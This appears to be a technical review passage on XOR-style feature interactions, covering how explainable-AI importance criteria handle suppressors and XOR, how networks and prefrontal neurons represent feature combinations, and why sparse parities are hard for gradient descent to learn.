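Haufe and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that a developer may want the full list of features a model uses, for example to remove unused ones, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. They also question what it means for a model to "use" x₂ in Example B, where the output is independent of x₂. When x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. But changing x₂ in the input while holding x₁ fixed changes the output by the same amount, so the model uses x₂ in the sense given in this report's background section.

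### The criterion applied to XOR

Example B becomes XOR if the variables are bits and the subtraction is modulo 2. Let y and x₂ be independent fair bits. With ordinary subtraction, x₁ = y − x₂ is 1, 0 or −1. If x₁ is 1, then y = 1, and if x₁ is −1, then y = 0. If x₁ is 0, which happens half the time, y could be either. Modulo 2, −1 becomes 1, so x₁ = y XOR x₂.

| Quantity (bits) | Ordinary subtraction | XOR |
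|---|---|---|
| I(x₁; y) | 0.5 | 0 |
| I(x₂; y) | 0 | 0 |
| I(x₂; y \| x₁) | 0.5 | 1 |
| I(x₁, x₂; y) | 1 | 1 |

A method that has the statistical association property can still highlight x₁ with ordinary subtraction, but it cannot highlight any feature with XOR, even though the two features together determine the target.

A second problem is harder to fix. Two different processes can produce the same XOR table. In one, y is a bit of a secret message, x₂ is a random key and x₁ is the encrypted bit, so x₁ = y XOR x₂. The key is a suppressor, and changing it would not change the message. In the other, x₁ and x₂ are the two switches of a staircase lamp and y is the state of the lamp, so y = x₁ XOR x₂. Both switches are causes of y, and flipping either one always changes the lamp. If the inputs to each process are fair, independent bits, the joint distributions are identical, with the same four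 rows at probability 1/4 each. Any statistic that depends only on the distribution must therefore give the key and switch x₂ the same importance. Association with the target, for example, is zero for both.

Martin and Haufe, who also co-wrote the formalization paper, use causal knowledge to separate such cases. Shapley values average what a feature adds over all sets of other features, and their variant sets those other features by intervention instead of observing them. If someone overwrites the encrypted bit, it no longer depends on the key or the message, so the key gives no information about the message and gets zero importance. If someone fixes the key, the encrypted bit still depends on the message and gives information about it, so the encrypted bit is important. In the lamp example, if someone fixes either switch, the other still determines whether the lamp is on, so both are important.

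These results are sensible, but the method needs the causal graph, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness can't recover that graph from XOR data. The encrypted bit is also important here despite being independent of the message. This doesn't contradict Martin and Haufe's proof, which guarantees zero importance for a feature if the graph blocks every path between it and the target. Blocked paths and statistical independence are equivalent only in a faithful graph.

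Martin and Haufe themselves say that scoring features one at a time is not enough. Their example is the product of two independent fair variables, and they claim that neither variable matters alone. This is correct if the variables take the values −1 and +1, which makes the product XOR. But they print the values as 0 and 1, which makes the product AND, so each variable alone is informative. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also describe their definition of importance as univariate and leave interacting features to later work.

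The formalization paper is less careful on this point. Haufe and colleagues list several purposes of XAI, including finding the genetic factors behind a disease that depends on a complex interaction, which classical statistics might miss. They argue that the statistical association property is necessary for every purpose they list. But if the interaction is a pure XOR, this property rules out the factors the geneticist is looking for.

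In practice, most interacting features are individually associated with the answer to some degree, so total failure should be rare, but partial failure is easier to find. In the earlier example where one city statement in ten contains *not*, the statement's truth is associated with the underlying claim but independent of whether *not* is present. A method with the property could highlight the claim but would have to ignore *not*, even though a model that ignored *not* would be wrong about every negated statement.

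Extending the criterion to groups helps only a little. One could call a feature important if it belongs to a group that is associated with the target but contains no smaller group that is. This rule correctly selects both features in balanced XOR, but in Example B it selects x₁ and leaves out the suppressor. It also still leaves out *not* when one statement in ten is negated, because the truth of the underlying claim is then associated with the target by itself, so a group containing both features doesn't qualify.

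### XOR in the XAI-TRIS benchmark

The same research group ran into this problem when it built a test that included an XOR. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made sets of 40,000 images, each 64 × 64 pixels, with four-block shapes on a noisy background. In the XOR version, every image contains a T and an L in fixed places. In one class, both shapes are brighter than the background or both are darker. In the other class, one shape is brighter and one is darker. All four combinations are equally common.

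Each pixel of the T and the L is bright half the time and dark half the time in both classes, so it is independent of the label. The benchmark nevertheless counts the pixels of both shapes as the important ones. If importance required association with the label, no pixel in these images could be important.

Clark and colleagues require that an important feature has a statistical association with the target "or is associated to it by construction". The second condition allows a feature that is independent of the target to count as important. They also say their set of important pixels is equivalent to the set selected by statistical association alone, which is wrong for the XOR images.

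The clause gives the intuitive answer, but it depends on how someone made the data rather than on the data itself. Someone could produce the same images by choosing the label and the brightness of the T at random and then calculating the brightness of the L from them. The T would then be the encryption key. The clause works in a benchmark, whose makers can declare which pixels carry the signal, but it is little help with data of unknown origin.

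Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods, and in some versions of the images they smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels became correlated. Background pixels near the shapes then act as suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the noise on the shapes. The networks solved the XOR task with at least 99.9% accuracy. Yet on XOR images with smoothed noise, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network located the shapes better than nearly all the methods. These images suit such a filter, because the shapes have sharp outlines and the smoothed background has none. Even so, the result means that most of the methods added little to what was visible in the image.

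### PatternLocal on an XOR target with a suppressor

The covariance method that handles suppressors well in linear problems fails on XOR, because the correct output is independent of each input, so every covariance is zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which adapts the method. PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model around the input to be explained, as LIME does. It then gives more weight to real examples near that input and scores each feature by its covariance with the approximation's output.

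Their demonstration combines XOR with a suppressor. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent standard Gaussian signals and d independent Gaussian noise. The model sees

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. This is XOR applied to the signs of the two signals. Feature x₃ is a suppressor that lets the model recover both signals, since (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

Near a given input, the linear approximation has weights proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For example, if s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5, the weights are −0.5, 1 and 1.5, so a method that reports them ranks the suppressor first. But the noise cancels in the weighted sum:

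−0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃ = −0.5s₁ + s₂.

The sum's covariances with x₁, x₂ and x₃ are −0.5, 1 and 0, so PatternLocal returns those values. In a simulation with 2,500 samples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave the suppressor almost no importance, while LIME and gradients gave it a substantial share.

Like x₃, both x₁ and x₂ are independent of the target, since knowing the sign of one signal doesn't help predict the sign of the product. By the statistical association property, PatternLocal should therefore score all three features at zero. Its scores are more useful than that because it tests for association with an approximation of the model instead of with the target.

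The exact zero also depends on how the method weights the data. Gjølbye and colleagues state the result for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and these change when nearby examples get more weight. If d has a standard deviation of 1 and the weights follow a Gaussian curve of the same width, the scores for the example above become −0.125, 0.375 and 0.25, and the suppressor outranks x₁. With a curve ten times as wide, the suppressor's score falls to about 1.5% of the larger of the other two scores. With a very narrow curve, PatternLocal returns the original weights, including the suppressor's. This is a problem for nonlinear models, because explaining them one input at a time calls for a narrow curve.

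PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR images of XAI-TRIS. However, Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, on a separate set of images whose correct pixels were known, and someone explaining a real model would not know the correct pixels. On a task of recognising the shape of artificial lesions in brain scans, about 97% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 89% for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the input. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that this measure penalises PatternLocal for many faint scores that other methods suppress.

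### Which question each criterion answers

The background section separated three questions: whether a feature is associated with the target in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether one can read it from the model's activations. The statistical association property concerns the first question, for one feature at a time. Conditional mutual information extends it to combinations of features, and a positive value shows that an ideal predictor could use the feature to predict the target better. Neither involves a model, so to find out whether a particular model uses the feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

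The phrase "by construction" and Martin and Haufe's interventions concern a separate causal question about how the target came about in the world. This question accounts for much of the disagreement over suppressors. PatternLocal falls between association and use because it starts from the model's local behaviour and then filters out features that don't vary with it in the data.

| Test of importance | What it requires | A switch of the lamp | The suppressor in Example B |
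|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with the target alone | data | no | no |
| Informative given some other features | data | yes | yes |
| Changing it alone changes the model's output | the model | yes | yes |
| Informative when others are set by intervention | data and causal graph | yes | no |

The conclusions about which features change the output assume that the model does the task perfectly. Only the intervention test counts the switch as needed and the suppressor as not needed. It is also the only test that requires the causal graph.

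None of these tests shows whether a feature is readable from the network. A perfect model for Example B outputs y, which is independent of x₂, so nobody can read x₂ from the output even though the model used x₂ to compute it. Likewise, neither input to an XOR is readable from a correct final answer, although both are present at the first layer and used to compute it. Whether an observer can read them at the layers in between depends on how the network represents them.

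## How networks and brains represent combinations of features

Suppose one layer of a network stores two bits, a and b, along two separate directions. Switching a on moves the activation vector by u, and switching b on moves it by v:

r(a, b) = r₀ + a u + b v.

The four cases then lie at the corners of a parallelogram, which is a square if u and v are perpendicular and equally long. The two cases with a XOR b = 1 are at opposite corners, and so are the two with a XOR b = 0.

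### Why no line separates the XOR classes

A linear classifier adds up the activations with fixed weights, adds a constant, and answers 1 when the result f is positive. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so for any choice of weights

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0).

To get XOR right, f would have to be negative in both cases on the left and positive in both cases on the right, which is impossible. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, the rule "answer 1 if a + b exceeds 0.5" fails only when both bits are 1. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75% when the four cases are equally common. For parity, the limit is still 75% with three bits and falls to about 62% with ten.

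Standard training usually doesn't find even that classifier. On balanced XOR data, the best-fitting logistic regression assigns every case a probability of one half, so it is no more accurate than guessing.

When the cases are not equally common, the best linear classifier misclassifies only the rarest one. In the earlier mix, where one city statement in ten contains *not*, the rarest case makes up 5% of the data, so a linear classifier with access only to the claim and the negation can reach 95% accuracy.

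### Adding the product

XOR becomes linear once the representation has a third coordinate for "a and b", which is the product ab in the earlier formula a + b − 2ab.

The new coordinate lifts the corner (1, 1) out of the plane, so the four cases form a tetrahedron. A plane can separate the corners of a tetrahedron into any two groups, so a linear classifier can compute all sixteen yes-or-no functions of a and b.

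A network needs only two hidden units to do this. A *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula is

a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the bits that are on, and the second detects that both are.

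The hidden units have the same values when only a is on as when only b is on, so an observer of this layer can guess a correctly only 75% of the time. Another two-unit network, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), also computes XOR, but its hidden units have the same values when both inputs are off as when both are on. Two networks with the same outputs can thus lose different information about the inputs in their hidden layers.

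### When the encoding of one feature depends on another

A network doesn't need a dedicated unit for "a and b". Whatever the four activation vectors are, one can write them as

r(a, b) = r₀ + a u + b v + ab d,

where

d = [r(1, 1) − r(0, 1)] − [r(1, 0) − r(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of switching a on when b is on, and the second is the same effect when b is off. The vector d therefore measures how much the encoding of a depends on b. If d is zero, the four cases form a parallelogram. If d has a component outside the plane of u and v, that component adds the dimension needed for a linear readout to give XOR exactly. If d is small and lies in the plane, the four cases form another quadrilateral whose diagonals still cross.

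Such a dependence can arise by accident. Most transformers, the type of network behind current language models, rescale their activation vectors at every layer. This rescaling alone can make the effect of one feature depend on another.

How well XOR can be read then depends on noise. Suppose u and v are perpendicular with length 1, and d is perpendicular to both with length 0.1. The best plane for separating XOR is only about 0.025 from each of the four cases, while a plane for reading a can be 0.5 from each. If the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.025, a linear classifier reads a almost perfectly but reads XOR correctly only 84% of the time. A weakly readable XOR may therefore be a side effect of how a network stores a and b, which matters when interpreting probes on language models.

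### The cost of keeping many combinations

Storing n bits along separate directions takes n dimensions. Adding the product of every pair takes another n(n − 1)/2, and making every yes-or-no function of the bits linearly readable takes 2ⁿ − 1 in all. For ten bits, the totals are 10, 55 and 1,023 dimensions.

When few features are active at once, a network can store many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions this takes for m features of which at most k are active. If a later step can recover the features by any method, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. If each feature must be readable by a weighted sum, about k² log m are enough, and the minimum is not much lower.

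With 1,000 features and ten active at once, there are 499,500 possible pairs, of which 45 are active. If the network treats each pair as an additional feature, k rises from 10 to 55 and k² log m grows almost sixtyfold, mostly because k is squared. This is an upper bound, because the original features determine the pairs and a more compact arrangement may exist. Still, a network of limited width probably can't keep every combination in a form that a linear classifier can read reliably.

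### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists found the same geometry in recordings from the brain. A neuron has *pure selectivity* if its firing rate depends on one feature of the task, and *linear mixed selectivity* if its rate is a sum of separate responses to several features. If its rate is not such a sum, it has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*. In the notation above, only neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity contribute to d.

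Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects in sequence and had to remember both and their order. After a delay, it either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. The four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two types of test gave 24 conditions.

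Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. To see how much information this selectivity carried, Rigotti and colleagues added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both types of test. A linear decoder could still read the type of test from the whole population, because the neurons still responded differently to particular combinations of objects and test.

They then estimated how many of the 2²⁴ ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear decoder could carry out, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The dimensionality reached its maximum of 24, compared with less than 8 for simulated neurons with pure selectivity. There were too few recorded neurons for this, so Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population by copying neurons and swapping the object labels, which makes the maximum an extrapolation.

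When the monkeys failed to look at the objects in the correct order, the dimensionality fell from its near-maximal value of 12 for that half of the task. A decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. Removing the linear part of each neuron's response preserved the difference between correct and error trials, while removing the nonlinear part eliminated it. On error trials, the monkeys' brains still encoded the separate features but encoded their combinations more weakly.

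A similar pattern appeared in mice performing a navigation task built on XOR, where the rewarded direction depended on the combination of an earlier cue and a later one. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the XOR of the two cues on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex.

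Both results are correlations, so a lapse of attention could have weakened the coding of combinations and separately caused the mistake. Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove units and measure the effect on performance. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten units either to compute XOR or to copy one input. They scored each unit by its synergy with the others in its layer. Performance on XOR deteriorated quickly when they removed the most synergistic units first, and much less when they started with the least synergistic.

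Proca and colleagues also trained networks with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. Dropout made the hidden units more redundant, and the copying networks then tolerated the loss of more than half their units. The XOR networks were still sensitive to the loss of synergistic units.

### Separability and generalization

High dimensionality can make it harder for a decoder to generalize. If the four combinations of a and b have unrelated positions, a decoder can separate them in any way, but what it learns about a when b is off doesn't help it when b is on. What it learns does carry over if the four positions form a perfect square, because switching a on then always moves the activations in the same direction.

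Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured both properties in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys learned whether to release or hold a button for each of four images, and which images led to a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, the monkeys usually responded correctly to images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they were inferring which set of rules (the *context*) applied.

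Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Bernardi and colleagues defined *shattering dimensionality* as the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 divisions, where guessing gives 0.5. Their second measure, *cross-condition generalization performance*, tests a decoder on conditions left out of its training. For example, they trained a decoder to identify the context on rewarded conditions and tested it on unrewarded ones.

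A moderately distorted square can support both XOR decoding and generalization. In the earlier example, let d have length ε instead of 0.1. Without noise, a decoder for a trained only on cases with b on also classifies the cases with b off correctly, as long as ε is less than 1. At ε = 0.5, the gap around the best plane for XOR is about a quarter of the gap for a.

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75 just before an image appeared and 0.88 to 0.89 afterwards. It was higher than in simulated data where context, reward and action each had their own perpendicular direction. Before the image appeared, decoders for context and reward nevertheless generalized to new conditions in all three areas. Afterwards, context could still be decoded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of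 about 0.9, but the context decoder there generalized no better than chance.

On error trials, generalization for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07, nearly as much in two of the three areas, but these falls were not significant and their uncertainty was about three times greater. The results therefore do not show that errors affected only the geometry.

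Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's second hidden layer, only these two properties generalized across digits, but a linear decoder could read out all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four almost perfectly. One of these splits is the XOR of the two properties, which the network was not trained to report.

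### What changes while a brain learns XOR

The monkeys in the experiments above had already learned their tasks, but Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded neural activity starting with the first session of a new task. Two macaques saw a blue or green colour, followed by a square or a diamond. They received a reward only after blue with square or green with diamond. The animals only had to keep their eyes fixed on the screen. As they learned, they looked away early more often when no reward was coming.

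Wójcik and colleagues compared the recordings with two models. In one, neurons respond to colour, shape and their XOR in random proportions. In the other, which they call minimal, neurons respond strongly only to the XOR. The minimal model places the four colour-shape combinations at two points, so neither colour nor shape can be decoded by itself. A colour decoder trained only on squares would work for squares but give the wrong answer for every diamond.

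| Arrangement of the four cases | Is a readable? | Is XOR readable? | Decoder for a, trained with b off and tested with b on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | yes | no, at most 75% | correct |
| Moderately distorted square | yes | yes | correct |
| Random positions | yes | yes | chance on average |
| XOR only | no | yes | always wrong |

The table assumes four equally common cases and little noise.

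The 376 recorded neurons began close to the random model and ended closer to the minimal one. Decoding of colour and shape became less accurate over training, as did decoding of the shape's width, which never affected the reward. Decoding accuracy for XOR didn't change significantly. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the largest component of the activity grew from 47% to 58% of the variance. The electrodes moved between sessions, so these are changes in the population, not in individual neurons tracked over time.

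Since the XOR determined the reward, a neuron that responds to it might simply signal that juice is coming. Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second experiment with two new colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as the old ones. They looked at activity before the shape appeared, when the animal could tell from the colour which of the two shape rules applied but couldn't yet predict the reward. At first, a neuron's preference between the two rules with the old colours didn't predict its preference with the new ones (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37. This is good evidence that the brain came to use a common code for the rule, but reward could still explain the XOR responses in the first experiment.

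The fall in dimensionality seems to contradict Rigotti and colleagues, who associated high dimensionality with correct answers. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their animals trained on the complete task from the first day, and it never changed. In many other studies, monkeys learned a task in parts or alternated between several tasks, so information that was irrelevant in one block became relevant in the next. Keeping many combinations readable is useful when an animal may need any of them later. If only one combination will ever matter, a simpler code is enough and resists noise better. In simulations, networks that had to solve the XOR task with low total activity also developed the minimal code.

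### A transformer trained on an XOR sequence

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they have to work out for themselves which features to combine. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with a sequence of bits in which every third bit is the XOR of the two before it and the others are random. No bit predicts any other by itself, and nothing marks where each group of three begins.

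At any moment, the process that generates the sequence is in one of five states. It is about to start a new group, it has produced a first bit of 0 or of 1, or it has produced both random bits and must now output 0 or 1. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the bits can assign a probability to each state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a *belief state*. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then seeing the bit x changes it to

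η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of producing x and moving from one state to another, and 1 is a column of ones. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who joins at a random point and sees one bit still expects 0 and 1 equally next, whether that bit was 0 or 1. But the two cases produce different belief states, which lead to different predictions one step later. If the next bit is 0, the probability of another 0 is 2/3 after "00" and 1/3 after "10", because there is a one in three chance that the coming bit is the XOR of the two just seen. A good predictor must therefore preserve distinctions that don't affect its next prediction. This sequence has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

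Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. For another process, in which the next prediction reveals the belief state, the map worked well at the final layer. For the XOR sequence, it failed at every individual layer but worked when they joined the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between belief states in that joint representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

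The full belief state is missing from the final layer because that layer only has to produce the next prediction, so it can merge belief states that predict the same bit. A researcher who examined one layer at a time would therefore have concluded that the network had no complete linear representation of the state it needs.

The joint vector is several times as long as a single layer's, which makes a good linear fit easier, and the controls with shuffled labels and held-out data were for the other process. The result also shows only that the belief states can be read from the activations, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs the updating rule. They cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the XOR sequence perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so training produced the linear arrangement even though the task does not require it.

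### Separate beliefs and what they leave out

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later attributed the shapes of such representations in transformers to a restricted form of the updating rule that attention can carry out.

A second line of work concerns processes made of several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to represent such a process. A *joint* representation tracks the probability of every combination of the parts' states, while a *factored* one tracks each part separately, in directions perpendicular to those used for the other parts. For five parts with three-dimensional states, the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one only 10.

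A factored representation can lose the relationship between two bits. Suppose an observer knows that exactly one of a and b is 1, but not which. The joint belief gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible cases, while the separate beliefs about a and b are both 50/50. An observer who knows only that the bits are equal has the same separate beliefs, as does one who knows nothing about them. The joint representation has three dimensions and the factored one has two, because it lacks the dimension that carries the XOR.

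A factored representation loses no information if the parts remain independent once the observer has seen the tokens. In that case, the transformers that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained used about ten dimensions, although they had room for many more. When the researchers added dependence between the parts, the networks still learned a factored representation first, although this made them less accurate, and only gradually used more dimensions. None of these experiments used XOR data. If the same tendency holds there, a network would first represent the separate features and only later the relation between them.

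*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other. An observer's beliefs about the two agents stay separable despite this feedback if they start out uncorrelated. Transformers trained on the interaction developed a separate linear representation for each agent.

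## Why combinations are hard to find, in training and in analysis

If the target is the parity of three bits out of 50 fair, independent ones, a few dozen examples are enough to confirm a correct guess of which three matter. But a guess with two of the three right looks no better than a guess with none right, because the target is independent of the bits in either guess. Testing guesses therefore gives no hint of how to improve a partly correct one. This makes the combination hard to find, both for a researcher searching the data and for a network that has to learn it through many small adjustments.

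### The number of candidates

A list of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and about 41 billion sets of four. Screening features one at a time would shorten the list, but for XOR it would discard the features that together determine the answer.

Checking every candidate also produces false alarms. If a researcher tests all 499,500 pairs at the usual 5% significance level, about 25,000 will pass even if no pair is related to the target. Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 1 in 10 million for pairs and 3 in 10 billion for triples.

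The stricter threshold requires less extra data than one might expect. Suppose the XOR of one pair agrees with the target 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a researcher needs about 200 examples when testing only that pair and about 950 when testing all pairs. For an equally strong parity of three features, testing all triples takes about 1,300 examples. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the amount of computing grows in proportion to the number itself. Without noise, 40 examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right triple, since a wrong one matches all 40 answers with a probability of about one in a trillion. Even then, the researcher might have to try all 166 million triples to find it.

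### Information estimates from finite samples

These figures assume that the researcher knows the features combine as a parity. Someone who doesn't know the form of the combination can estimate mutual information instead. The usual estimate puts observed frequencies in place of the probabilities in the formula, and for unrelated variables it is too high on average. Even unrelated variables look slightly associated in a finite sample, and the estimate can't be negative, so these chance associations don't cancel out. If x has A possible values, y has B, and the number of examples N is large, the average excess for unrelated x and y is about

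(A − 1)(B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 1,000 examples, a single bit appears to provide 0.0007 bits of information about an unrelated bit, which is negligible. Ten fair bits together have 1,024 possible values, or about one example for each. The formula is no longer accurate here, but a direct calculation gives about 0.63 bits of apparent information about an unrelated answer. With 10,000 examples, the ten bits still appear to provide about 0.08 bits.

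This error looks just like synergy, because the ten bits seem to provide almost no information about the answer individually but a lot together. A common check is to shuffle the answers among the examples, which destroys any real relation between the bits and the answers, and see how large the estimate still is.

Activations are continuous, so researchers often sort them into bins before estimating information. Three activations with ten bins each have 1,000 possible combinations. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, acknowledge that even moderately coarse bins can cause substantial error. They use bins anyway because they need estimates throughout training and care more about trends than exact values. But a trend is reliable only if the error stays roughly constant, and the error may change if the activations spread over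 more bins during training.

### Sparse parity and the statistical-query bound

Learning theorists study the same search as the *sparse parity* problem. The input is n fair, independent bits, the target is the parity of k of them, and the learner has to find out which k. Write the bits as +1 and −1, let S be the set of relevant bits, and let χ_S(x) be their product. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, the difficulty comes from one property of these products:

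E[χ_S(x) χ_T(x)] = 1 if T = S, and 0 otherwise.

The *statistical-query* model describes a learner that never sees individual examples. It can ask for the average of any function of the input and the target, and it receives an answer that may be off by up to τ. For functions with values between −1 and 1, the squares of a query's correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1. A query can therefore have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. If the true parity is not among these, the learner may get the same answer as if the target were a coin flip, and it has ruled out at most 1/τ² candidates. In the worst case, the number of queries it needs is at least about

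τ² × (number of sets of k bits among n).

For three relevant bits among 1,000 and τ = 0.1, that is 1.7 million queries. With k and τ fixed, the number of queries grows as nᵏ, even though about k log n examples contain enough information to identify S.

This bound matters for neural networks because the standard way to train them is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average error. That direction is an average over examples, and it is noisy when the batch of examples is small. Barak and colleagues note that, with a constant level of noise, the number of computational steps gradient descent needs on any architecture is at least n raised to a power proportional to k.

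Methods that use individual examples exactly are not always subject to the bound. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to S, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations quickly however large k is. A few wrong labels make this method fail. Researchers believe that when some labels are wrong, every method needs at least n raised to a power proportional to k steps, as in the bound. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

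### Progress before accuracy moves

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network on parities of k bits among n, with k from two to four and n equal to 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in nearly every set-up reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the theoretical limit, though the exponent got worse for larger n. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose quickly.

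Two results suggest that training is not a random search that eventually succeeds by chance, although this pattern looks like one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

The real explanation is that a nonlinear unit responds slightly to many combinations of its inputs. Take five bits with the target x₁x₂, and a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. If training rewards the unit for following the target, the average gradient for weight i is

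−E[x₁x₂xᵢ × (1 if the bits add up to more than 0, otherwise 0)].

This equals −3/16 for x₁ and x₂ and +1/16 for each of the other three bits. The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest, even though neither relevant bit alone is informative about the target and a single ReLU unit can't compute XOR.

Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. For the same starting weights, it shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so it takes about n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from noise. They found that the weights moved steadily while accuracy stayed flat, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't show that a network has learned nothing. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires very large batches and special initial weights, so it covers only some of the cases where they saw learning succeed.

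Later work has sharpened the contrast between what a network can represent and what training finds. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the parity of all n bits in a model built as a tree of two-bit XORs. Training this model can't get trapped in a false minimum, at least among solutions of minimum norm, but gradient descent still can't learn parities in a reasonable number of steps. From some starting points, every downhill path has order at least n/2. This means, roughly, that the error falls no faster than the (n/2)th power of the distance moved, so small steps barely reduce it.

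Networks can nevertheless learn some fairly large parities without hints. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on inputs in which only half the bits were relevant. With 16 bits, there are 12,870 possible sets of eight relevant bits. A transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention, both learned the right set from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. They then classified new inputs correctly.

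### Staircase functions

A combination is much easier to learn if the target also contains smaller parts of it. Compare the product x₁x₂x₃ with

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where each bit is +1 or −1. Of the three bits, only x₁ is correlated with y by itself. Among the cases with x₁ = 1, however, y equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ is correlated with it as well. If x₂ is also 1, then y = 2 + x₃. A learner can find the bits one after another. With 1,000 bits to choose from, that takes at most 1,000 + 999 + 998 = 2,997 tests, compared with up to 166,167,000 for the product alone.

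Functions of this kind are called staircase functions. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on two targets with 30 input bits, one the product of ten bits and the other a staircase leading up to that product. The network fit the staircase almost perfectly, learning its terms in order of size, but made no progress on the product alone.

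Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to staircases with missing steps. They define the *leap* L of a target as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for y above, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. They conjecture that a network trained on fresh examples needs about n^(L−1) steps, or about n steps when L = 1. In a test with 100 bits and a target with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, the error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits.

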